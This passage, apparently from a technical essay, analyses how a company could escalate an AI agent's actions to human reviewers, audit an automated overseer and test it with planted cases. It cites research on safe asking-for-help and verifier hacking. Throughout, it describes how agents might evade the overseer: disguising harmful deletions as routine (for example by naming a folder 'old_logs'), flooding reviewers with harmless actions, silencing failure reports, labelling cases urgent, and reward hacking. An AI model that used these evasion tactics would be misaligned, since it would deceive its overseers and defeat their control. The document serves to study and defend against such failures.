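Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. With C = 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With C = 50, the best escalation rate was 72%. Escalating fewer actions worked better because it saved the reviewer's attention for the riskier ones.

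Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, and three AI personas with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they labeled the same actions. The simulation shows that escalating more can reduce safety under plausible assumptions, but its numbers don't establish how many cases an engineer should handle in a day.

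Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to give the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates only 26%, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could find this method by chance and earn reward for it. MONA removes the incentive to plan it, because the harmless actions get no credit for a later approval.

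### What delay does to training

The simplest way to handle a pending review is to pause the agent. The number of paused agents equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time from escalation to verdict. At 16 cases an hour, about 6 copies of the maintenance agent are idle at any moment. At 19 an hour, about 21 are idle, and each paused copy occupies a test system that the company can't use for anything else.

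Users of coding agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes human approval as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., which would have been impossible if it had needed to wait for his approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This figure comes from Anthropic itself and measures convenience rather than the quality of the decisions.

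Pausing whole training batches delays training even more. Many training systems collect a batch of actions, score all of them and then update the agent once. If 1.6% of actions need an engineer, a batch of 64 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, assuming they occur independently. The whole batch then waits for an engineer, so training slows to the speed of human review and stops at night.

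The alternative is to train on the scored actions and add the late verdicts when they arrive. This is simpler with MONA than with ordinary reinforcement learning, because a late score for step 3 affects only step 3. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would also change the totals the agent should have received for steps 1 and 2.

However, the agent that receives the verdict is no longer quite the one that took the action. Algorithms such as GRPO correct for this by multiplying the update by

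probability of the action now / probability when the agent took it.

Suppose the agent proposed a repair command when its probability of doing so was 20%, and other updates have reduced that probability to 5% by the time an engineer approves the command. The approval then has only a quarter of its normal effect, because the effect is multiplied by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the probability has instead risen from 5% to 20%, the ratio is 4. The usual safeguard against large updates then cancels a favorable verdict completely but gives an unfavorable one four times its normal effect. A developer who plans to use late verdicts should therefore limit the ratio in both directions or discard verdicts that are too old.

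A late verdict also changes the baseline for the other actions in the group. In the earlier example with the slow storage server, leaving out the unjudged command gave the service restart an advantage of +0.225. If an engineer later scores the command 0.9, the restart's advantage should have been +0.16. The company can hold back the entire group until the verdict arrives, or train on the other actions immediately and accept this error. Waiting makes more sense in a group of four actions than in a group of sixteen, because a single score moves the average more in a smaller group.

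Engineers can save time by reviewing similar cases together. If the first repair command on an unfamiliar storage system takes 15 minutes to review and each further one takes 5, a batch of five takes 35 minutes instead of 75. But the first case has to wait for the others, and an engineer who misunderstands the storage system will probably misjudge all five. Batching is a poor choice when an agent is waiting with a service offline, but it suits cases where only the training score remains to be decided.

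### When a review times out

The company also has to decide what happens if no engineer answers in time. Under the assumptions of the queueing formula, the share of cases that wait longer than t hours is

P × e^(−(nμ − λ)t).

With a one-hour limit, 1% of cases time out when 16 arrive an hour, and 32% time out when 19 arrive an hour. At the higher rate, the default therefore decides nearly a third of the cases that the overseer and the stronger model couldn't settle. That share would be lower if engineers dropped the cases that timed out, since the queue would be shorter.

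The system can approve a restart by default because a restart is easy to undo. It should refuse a deletion by default, because approving it would defeat the purpose of escalating and would let the most deletions through when the engineers are busiest. Neither default is safe while a service is offline, so if the agent can't restore the old version, the system should alert an on-call engineer.

Putting urgent cases first makes such timeouts rarer. Suppose 4 of the 19 cases an hour involve a service that is offline. If engineers always take these next, the average wait for them falls from 53 minutes to about 3, while the average wait for the other 15 rises to 66. The company should use the state of the system to decide which cases are urgent. If it relied on the agent's description, training could teach the agent to call everything urgent.

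The training score needs a separate default when a review times out. Leaving the action unscored is usually safest, because a timeout is not evidence of whether the proposal was good. A fixed reward for timeouts would have the same problems as any other fixed reward for unjudged actions, and it would apply most often to proposals that arrive when the review queue is long.

The deadline for scoring an action can also differ from the deadline for deciding on it. The system might have to decide on a restart within an hour, while an engineer could still score the proposal from the saved record the next morning. The company can set the scoring deadline by how much the agent has changed. It might discard a score once the agent's probability of proposing the action has more than doubled or fallen by more than half.

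## Using reviewed cases to reduce later abstentions

Every escalated case that comes back with a verdict can also serve as a training example. An overseer that learns from these examples can score similar actions itself the next time, so it escalates less and the engineers have more time for unfamiliar cases. The maintenance company's overseer abstains on 800 actions a day. If that number falls by 10% a week (an invented rate, like the company's other figures), it reaches 200 after n weeks, where

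800 × 0.9ⁿ = 200, so n = log(0.25) / log(0.9) ≈ 13.

The savings depend on which cases the overseer learns to judge. If abstentions fall at the same rate for every kind of case, the engineers review 40 cases a day instead of 160, and the daily bill falls from $3,240 to $810. But the overseer will probably learn the easy cases first, which the stronger model already settles for $0.05 each. If all 600 cases it learns to judge are of this kind, the engineers still review 160 a day and the bill falls only to $3,210.

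### When a learner can safely stop asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation at each of T steps. The agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. In the company's case, the overseer would be the agent, a reviewer would be the mentor, and giving a verdict would count as acting.

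The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T steps safely, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

regret = Π μ(mentor's actions) − Π μ(agent's actions).

The agent never sees these payoffs, because it can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it must be able to apply an answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L × (distance between x and x′), where L is a constant.

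Even with this assumption, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor would certainly avoid one. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, where a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If it guesses wrong in about half of them, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, which reduces the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to roughly 1 in 80,000.

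The result changes if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that a learner who sees the mentor's answer after every step can keep its mistakes to d, whatever situations it faces. A finite VC dimension is a weaker condition, but it is enough if the situations are not too concentrated. Suppose an engineer approves deleting any folder that nobody has opened for a certain number of days, and the overseer has to learn the number. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent could keep choosing folders ever closer to the cutoff. An agent that learns to propose deletions just past the apparent cutoff would concentrate the cases in much the same way.

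Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. It combines two rules:

- It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually acts on a policy drawn according to these weights, and it asks at random now and then to keep learning.
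- It asks whenever the situation is unfamiliar, which means that no earlier question within a distance r led the mentor to choose the action that the agent is about to take.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits the loss from each one to L × r. With the r used in the proof, the product of these two limits shrinks to zero while the number of questions still grows more slowly than T. A smaller r reduces the loss from each mistake, but the agent then needs more questions to cover the same range of situations.

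Familiarity here depends on what the mentor has answered. A restart command that the agent has run a thousand times without review is still unfamiliar, and the mentor's approval of a restart doesn't make a deletion on the same server familiar.

### Irreversible environments

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment where its actions determine later situations and nobody resets it after a mistake. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to heaven forever and the other to hell, and no agent can tell which is which without help.

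The proof first adapts an algorithm that learns from an answer at every step so that it can learn from occasional questions. Adding the familiarity check makes the algorithm avoid catastrophes almost as well as the mentor. The last step shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that ends up in a disastrous state is therefore still compared with a mentor who began where the agent did, not with the best it could do from that state.

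The theorem guarantees only a slow decline in how often the overseer asks questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the limits on both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is almost as fast as T when n is large. The limit on the share of steps with a question falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For that limit to fall to a quarter, the reduction the company hopes for in 13 weeks, T has to grow by a factor of 4^(2n+2), which is 256 for n = 1 and about 18 trillion for n = 10. These are worst-case limits and a real overseer may learn much faster, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a steady fall of 10% a week.

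In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to measure distances perfectly and to know the class of policies in advance. They expect starting from existing data, such as a company's past reviews, could improve the limits considerably.

### A pessimistic agent

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) decides when to ask its mentor without using a measure of distance. It considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95%, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this value, and always asks when the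 value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. For any such event, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Observations made before the event can't favor the true model over this one. As long as this model stays in the set the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

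The probability that the agent breaks such a precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (initial probability of the model in which the event ends all reward).

If that initial probability is 1%, then β = 99.99% limits the risk to 1%. With β = 95%, the formula gives an upper bound of 5, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

This agent can surpass its mentor, unlike one that only imitates. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the agent learns to take the one with the higher reward more than half the time. But the true world and the mentor's policy must be among the models the agent considers, and the required calculations are generally infeasible. The results on performance and asking the mentor hold only in the long run, with no indication of how long that is.

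### New kinds of action and fallible reviewers

A changing agent doesn't in itself violate the assumptions of the two papers on asking for help. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the situations may depend in any way on earlier events, so they may include actions the agent has learned to propose because of the overseer's scores. However, the limit on the number of questions grows with the spread of situations, and each new storage system or tool widens that spread. If new kinds of action keep causing 100 abstentions a day and only the other 700 fall by 10% a week, the company needs more than 18 weeks to reach 200 a day. If new kinds of action cause 200 abstentions a day, it never reaches 200.

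Local generalization is harder to defend, because the commands for deleting a folder of old logs and a folder with the only backups may differ by a single character. Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They answer that a suitable description of the situation would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The overseer needs only a distance based on such a description, but for the two folders that distance has to reflect their contents.

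The theorems allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but they measure the agent's regret against that mentor. Suppose an engineer wrongly approves one irreversible deletion in every 1,000 reviews. An overseer that did as well as the engineer would have about a 95% chance of wrongly approving at least one in 3,000 reviews. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the application. They also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, but engineers disagree, get tired and change their minds.

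Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only events that have never happened, so a reviewer's mistake also weakens it. Once a mentor has deleted the only copy of a company's accounts, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. They add that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions even if the mentor would never have carried it out.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

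The agents in these theorems decide only whether to ask about each situation they meet. In active reward learning, the learner also chooses the questions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main aim is to reduce epistemic uncertainty quickly, often by asking about cases on which several reward models disagree. The robot in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) has three reward models and asks a person to choose between two possible movements. It looks for pairs where each model strongly favors one movement but the models disagree on which. If all three models were unsure, the person might also find it hard to choose.

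Such methods can save a lot of human time. In the simulated tasks of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), a learner that requested demonstrations where it was most uncertain needed fewer of them than one that chose at random. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) improved on a standard active method by up to 30.8% in simulation when the robot could ask only a few questions. Their robot asks about the features of the task it is still uncertain about, and explains to the person what to look at. In a user study, each change helped, and the two together helped more. The company's overseer could likewise ask whether anybody still uses a database instead of asking for a general opinion on shutting it down.

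These results show faster learning, mostly in simulation, and offer no guarantee against catastrophe. A bad selection rule can be worse than none. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier rule whose flaws can completely prevent learning. The most informative questions can also be about cases that never arise, such as the unrealistic driving maneuvers in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021). Some methods therefore give more weight to uncertain cases that resemble many others. For the company, a verdict on a command that the agent proposes forty times a day is more useful than one on a bizarre script it will never propose again.

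If the overseer asked only when it was uncertain, it would never ask about "old_logs", the folder that it confidently misjudges. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) adds a rule that could lead it to ask. Under this rule, people also review behavior that the reward model rates very highly, to find undeserved high rewards. An agent in training moves towards highly rated behavior, so the company should spend some of its review time on such behavior.

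### Skewed samples and copied mistakes

An overseer that retrains only on escalated cases learns from an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 2% of all proposed deletions are harmful, but 30% of the escalated ones are. The retrained overseer may predict harm in 30% of all deletions and score routine ones too low. It also gets no corrections for the 320 actions a day that it confidently misjudges. Long review queues delay verdicts, which distorts the sample further.

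The company can correct for this by adding the random sample of confidently scored actions that engineers already check for recalibration, and weighting each case by the number of cases it represents. If engineers check 1% of the confidently scored deletions, each checked deletion counts as 100, while each escalated deletion counts as one. The weights restore the true proportion of harmful deletions, though a few heavily weighted cases can make the result erratic.

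A fall in abstentions doesn't show whether the overseer has learned to judge the cases or only to sound confident. If abstentions drop from 800 to 200 a day, the overseer scores 600 more actions daily. If it gets 5% of those 600 wrong and its other scores don't change, its selective risk rises from 3.5% to 3.6%. If it gets 40% wrong, the risk rises to 5.7%, even though abstentions fall by the same amount.

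Retraining can also make a reviewer's mistake more harmful. Occasional slips mostly cancel out if the overseer has many verdicts on similar cases, and it may even become more consistent than any one engineer. But the overseer also learns errors that all the engineers share, and it learns a wrong verdict if that is the only one on that kind of action. If the agent proposes such an action forty times a day, the overseer gives forty wrong scores a day, and the agent can learn to exploit them. The company should get independent verdicts from two engineers before the overseer starts to score a new kind of action by itself. It should also record which verdicts went into each retraining, so that it can remove a wrong one and retrain.

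### How foresight becomes hindsight

Engineers' verdicts are scarce, while the logs show some outcome for almost every action, so a company will be tempted to retrain its overseer on outcomes. Suppose it does this once a week with the rule

new forecast = 0.9 × old forecast + 0.1 × observed outcome.

In the earlier example, an agent turns off the reports of failed restarts. The overseer first scores this step 0.2, but the dashboard stays green afterwards, so the observed outcome is 0.9. If the group average stays at 0.5, the score rises above that average at the sixth update, and training begins to reinforce the step. After 13 updates, the score is 0.72, and outcomes account for three quarters of the weight in the forecast.

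If this process continues long enough, it turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues tested this only with approval that depended on outcomes from the start. The change may be harder to notice when retraining is gradual, because it looks like progress. Every week, the forecasts match the logs more closely and the overseer has less reason to abstain.

Learning from completed episodes does not necessarily bring back hacking immediately. Heath trained one model to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the foresight reward, in short runs that produced no hacking. But this method requires someone to identify the hacks in the training examples, and MONA is meant to work without that.

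The company should therefore retrain its overseer on verdicts that reviewers reached from the saved records without knowing the outcome. After an outage, an engineer may want to correct an earlier approval. The correction should go into the training data only if the record already contained a warning sign that the reviewer missed.

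## Testing an abstention policy

An abstention policy can fail while its daily figures improve. Coverage, the share of actions the overseer scores rather than abstains on, also rises when the agent learns to make bad actions look ordinary. To detect this, a company needs several measures, simpler policies for comparison, and engineers who check the scores the overseer gave without abstaining.

### What to measure

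The logs are enough to compute coverage, the share of actions that the overseer scores. Selective risk, the error rate among those scores, is harder to measure. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure. Such a failure triggers no review, so someone has to look for it among the scored actions.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) relates this risk to the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a share π of all scores would be wrong, and reviewers see a share b of the cases and catch a share R of the errors, then

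error rate among unreviewed scores = π(1 − R) / (1 − b).

In the invented maintenance company, π and b are both 8%, and escalation catches 480 of 800 errors, so R is 60% and the result is 3.5%. Once π and b are known, R and the result can each be calculated from the other, so they aren't independent evidence that the policy works.

To find out how many escalations change the verdict, the overseer must record the score it would have given and keep it from the reviewer. In the example, 480 of the 800 escalations change the verdict and the other 320 are needless. That share doesn't prove that the threshold is too strict, because even the cheapest policy in the earlier table abstains on 2,000 actions to prevent 660 errors, which makes two thirds of its abstentions needless. The escalations closest to the threshold are a better test. If the company accepts ten abstentions to prevent one error,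 about 10% of the escalations closest to the threshold should change the verdict. A second engineer should recheck some of the changed verdicts, because a reviewer can also replace a right score with a wrong one.

Average waiting time can hide the worst cases, so the company should also track the share of reviews that time out. It should separately measure cases in which a service is offline.

The agent's rate of unjudgeable actions is harder to measure during training, because the abstention rate also changes when the tasks or the overseer change. The company can measure it by giving the current agent a fixed set of tasks and having a frozen copy of the original overseer score its actions. If that copy abstains more often than it used to, the agent has changed. The company can detect changes in the overseer by having the current overseer score a stored set of old actions.

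| Movement | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rises with an unchanged overseer | The agent makes bad actions look familiar | Look for errors among confident scores; if they haven't increased, the agent may simply have improved |
| Coverage collapses overnight | Confidence values have shifted across the threshold | Compare their distribution before and after |
| Selective risk rises at steady coverage | The agent has found errors that the overseer makes confidently | Sort the errors by type of action |
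| Escalations near the threshold rarely change the verdict | The threshold is too strict, or reviewers approve too readily | Give reviewers cases with known answers |
| Waiting time rises with steady escalations | Reviews take longer, or cases arrive in bursts | Record the time spent on each review |
| The frozen overseer abstains more on the same tasks | The reward for unscored actions is too high | Lower it and repeat the measurement |

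A very small change in confidence values can make coverage collapse. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a system accepted a model's answers to mathematics problems if their confidence was at least 0.9. After the confidence values were adjusted, the highest fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73.0% to zero.

### What to compare it with

The measures mean little without a comparison, so the company should also test what happens when the overseer scores everything, when reviewers judge everything, and when the overseer escalates the same number of cases, chosen at random. The table assumes that reviewers are always right.

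| Policy | Errors caught | Wrong scores left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score everything | 0 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Escalate 800 random actions | 64 | 736 | 8.0% |
| Escalate the 800 least confident | 480 | 320 | 3.5% |
| Escalate everything | 800 | 0 | – |

Comparing a policy with random escalation separates the benefit of choosing cases well from the benefit of reviewing more of them. Here, escalating by the confidence signal prevents 416 more errors than random escalation, or 57% of the possible 736. Real signals can do much worse. In one test in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a stronger judge could review a quarter of the prompts. Escalating the prompts on which the first judge's scores were closest together achieved 5% of the possible gain over random choice, because close scores also reflected how hard the prompt was. Asking the first judge for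 95% confidence intervals and escalating the prompts with the widest ones achieved 26%.

The company's engineers would need 2,500 hours a day to review every action, so they can review only a random sample. If two engineers judge the sample independently, their disagreements also give an idea of how accurate the best available review is.

The overseer's scores shape the agent, so the company should also train a separate copy of the agent under each policy, from the same starting point, and compare the results. Engineers have to judge those results, because the overseer's scores would not show any error the agent has learned to exploit.

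### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

One might hope to avoid this work by studying the training logs more closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that logs alone cannot guarantee an answer. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, gives each answer a 1 or a 0. They call a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a hack, and make three main assumptions:

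- The verifier stays fixed during training, and so does the truth about which answers are correct.
- The verifier accepts every correct answer, so hacks are its only errors.
- The record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, and everything about the model's parameters, but no other information about correctness.

Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward. In the paper's simplest example, a model chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. Training reinforces the correct answer and the hack in proportion to how often the model gives each, so whichever starts out more common increases its lead. If the hack starts out more common, reward can rise while the model answers correctly less often.

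Moya and colleagues compare two possible truths to show that nobody can detect hacks from the record. Every accepted answer is correct in one, and some are wrong in the other. They consider the same training run under each truth, with the same random choices. Both runs start with the same model and draw the same prompt, so the model gives the same answer. The verifier's verdict is also the same, because it does not depend on which answers are actually correct, and so the update and every later step are the same too. Since the two records are identical, any alarm based on them goes off in both runs or in neither. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, however long the record gets.

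Knowing that some answers are hacks doesn't reveal which ones. For any scenario in which the model gives both correct answers and hacks, swapping those labels on all accepted answers gives a second scenario that also includes hacks and produces the same record. Any guess about whether a particular accepted answer is a hack is right in one scenario and wrong in the other, so any method of guessing is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

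The same swap shows that no update is guaranteed to make hacks less common without making correct answers less common. An update that achieves this would make correct answers less common if the hacks and correct answers were swapped. The usual methods of restraining training, such as penalizing distance from the original model, have the same problem because they too depend only on the model and the verifier.

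Suppose the company's overseer approves every deletion of a folder named "old_logs" after reading only the name. The training record is the same whether those folders hold old logs or the only copies of the accounts.

The proofs rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is. They don't show that every monitor fails, since knowledge of the task can exclude some possible truths. An engineer who knows where the accounting department keeps its files can rule out the harmless explanation. Dropping the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct answer wouldn't help, because it only adds possible truths. A foresight overseer gives graded scores, but the argument still applies if those scores depend only on what the overseer can see.

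Escalation adds outside knowledge, but only about the cases the overseer doubts. The record, including every reviewer's verdict, could be the same whether the overseer's confident scores were right or wrong. Reviewing only doubtful cases therefore cannot reveal confident errors, however good the reviewers are. The company also has to audit some confident scores, chosen at random so that no type of confident error is permanently exempt from review.

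### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues also show how audits can correct the training itself. Their method, projected audit correction, has four steps.

1. Audit each accepted answer with a known probability ρ.
2. From the hacks found, estimate h, the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes hacks more common. Each one counts 1/ρ times, to stand in for the hacks that nobody audited.
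3. From the verifier's rewards, estimate g, the direction that makes accepted answers more common.
4. Remove the part of h that points along g, and move the model against the rest, by −λ(h − (g·h / g·g) g), where λ sets the strength.

The correction is orthogonal to g, so a small step does not change the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct answers. Hacks become less common overall only if the correction lowers their probability by more than the verifier raises it.

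The first experiments used a contextual bandit, a simulated problem in which a model makes one choice per prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 rejected answers. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the model's choices. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

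Moya and colleagues then swapped the labels in one of these simulations and tested a penalty that uses only the verifier's rewards. Without the penalty, hacks declined and correct answers did not at every recorded moment under one labeling, and at none under the opposite labeling. With the strongest penalty, this happened at no recorded moment under the first labeling and at fewer than a quarter under the second. Changing the penalty's strength therefore changed which labeling it suited. Projected audit correction, which uses the missing information, reduced hacks and raised correctness throughout a longer run with a small neural network. In another test, where the audits covered a fixed set of answers, hacks remained common when the set was small and almost disappeared when it was large.

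In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a rule in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last of the six pairs. Each prompt included a hint with a correct last pair but mistakes before it, so copying it was a hack. Training lasted 20 rounds of 16 answers each. The table shows averages over five runs on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
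|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The acceptance rates alone could not distinguish the worst model from the best. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 292.6 for full auditing, and lowered correctness by two percentage points. Unlike the fixed sets in the bandit, these random audits could include any accepted answer.

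The labels mattered more than the projection in step 4. A simpler correction without projection ended slightly higher at every audit rate, with 98.4%, 97.2% and 96.1% correct. Projection mainly sped up improvement. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

This was an easy case for auditing. More than half of the accepted answers were hacks at the start, so almost any sample contained some, and the auditor was never wrong. The company would find far fewer errors. Auditing a quarter of its 9,200 daily scores would take 575 hours. If it audited only 300, each error found would have to count about 31 times, making the estimated direction very noisy. At rates the company can sustain, audits are more useful for measuring errors than for steering the model. They also reveal only the errors that engineers can recognize.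 If the engineers share a mistake with the overseer, the record would again be the same whether their shared judgment was right or wrong.

### How many confident scores to audit

If a share e of the confident scores is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

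If 300 random audits find no error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 random audits with no errors.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that a system's error rate is low. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked a language model's decisions about data from clinical trial plans. They confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident decisions and all 24 in a random sample, and the paper concludes that the method is about as accurate as fully manual work. But finding no errors in 24 decisions is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7%. *VERA-8B* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion about a system for finding audit risks in company filings. The system made five errors in the 258 of 310 filings it handled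 by itself, a selective risk of 1.94%. Its certification test still failed, so it issued no certificate.

The maintenance company should not expect an error-free sample either. With a selective risk of 3.5%, 300 audits would find about ten errors, and the true rate could then be as high as 5.6%. At 15 minutes and $20 each, 300 audits take 75 hours and cost $6,000, nearly two full days for all five engineers. Over 20 working days, the company would need to do 15 audits a day. The 160 escalated cases already fill the engineers' day, so the company must either escalate 15 fewer cases or hire a sixth engineer for $640 a day. A sample collected over a month also averages over changes in the agent, so it may hide a rise in errors in the last week.

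The overall error rate can also be low when the error rate on one dangerous type of action is high. If deletions make up 2% of the scored actions, 300 random audits include about six deletions. The company should audit deletions at a higher rate and weight the results accordingly when it calculates the overall error rate. Showing that the error rate on deletions alone is below 1% takes another 300 clean audits, all of deletions. If the company used a sample to set the threshold, it also needs fresh audits to test it, because a threshold tends to look better on the sample used to choose it than on new actions.

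Auditing too little can increase the engineers' total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) studies a system that may decide transactions by itself only where audits have shown it to be reliable. On one dataset, people had to review 27.0% of all cases, including audits, when the audit rate was 5%. This fell to 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%, because the additional evidence allowed more automation, but rose to 37.6% at 30%. On two other datasets, people had to review nearly every case when the audit rate was low.

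Audits can also set the threshold continuously. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, have an expert review every decision whose confidence is below the threshold, and audit the others with a small probability γ. The user chooses α, the share of all errors that may escape. After each error the expert finds, the threshold changes by a step size η times

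- −α, if the decision was below the threshold;
- (1 − γ − α)/γ, if an audit found the error above it.

With α = 10% and γ = 2%, an error among the doubtful decisions lowers the threshold by 0.1 steps. An error found by an audit raises it by 44 steps, because it represents about 50 errors that nobody reviewed. Random auditing alone would have to cover 90% of decisions to reach the same target.

Unlike the earlier calibrated threshold, this method keeps its guarantee when the agent changes, even if the decisions react to past audits. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaping errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. With η = 0.001, the difference is below 2.7 percentage points after 40,000 errors, which the company reaches in 50 days at 800 errors a day. The guarantee is therefore weak where errors are rare, and it assumes that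 the expert is never wrong. It also doesn't cover how many reviews the target requires. The company's overseer currently lets 40% of errors escape, and its earlier figures suggest that reaching 10% would take between 2,000 and 4,000 abstentions a day.

### Planted cases

Random audits rarely find rare errors, so the company should also plant actions whose correct score it already knows. Some should be unfamiliar actions on which the overseer ought to abstain, and others should be routine actions with odd wording, to reveal needless abstentions. The most important are unfamiliar or harmful actions made to look routine, because an agent can benefit from disguising them. Testers can write two versions of each, such as one that deletes the only backups from an accurately named folder and one that deletes them from a folder called "old_logs". If the overseer abstains on the first version and gives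 the second a high score, the misleading name alone caused the error.

In the hard part of RM-Bench, the style of the answers similarly misleads the judge. The small preference model that Xu and colleagues used was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, worse than guessing. When they escalated the 10.7% of all RM-Bench pairs that the model was least sure about, accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 49.2%, hardly better than the 48.0% from random escalation. Escalating 44.1% raised it to 65.3%, compared with 59.1% for random escalation, and escalating every pair raised it to 78.9%. A confidence signal that works well on average may therefore help much less where appearances mislead the judge, and the average would not show this.

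Gibbs and colleagues included a test set with disguises designed to fool automated judges, such as requests in encoded text. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes was used as its confidence that the response was safe. That share averaged 0.74 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones, so most disguises failed. Two of the three auditing methods still missed slightly more errors than the target allowed.

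The company must never run a planted action on a real system or train the agent on that action's score, and it should leave planted cases out of its coverage figures. It can also send some planted cases to the engineers to test their attention, as Anthropic did with testers in its study of approval prompts. The engineers shouldn't know which cases are planted.

If the overseer abstains on all 60 disguised deletions that testers planted, its miss rate on deletions of that kind is probably below 5%. That figure doesn't show how often the agent proposes such deletions, or whether the agent has found a disguise the testers didn't think of. During training, the agent tries far more variations than a few engineers can, and training reinforces the ones that earn high scores. The overseer may also do well only because it recognizes tests built from the same template, or because it trained on those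 examples and learned nothing more general.

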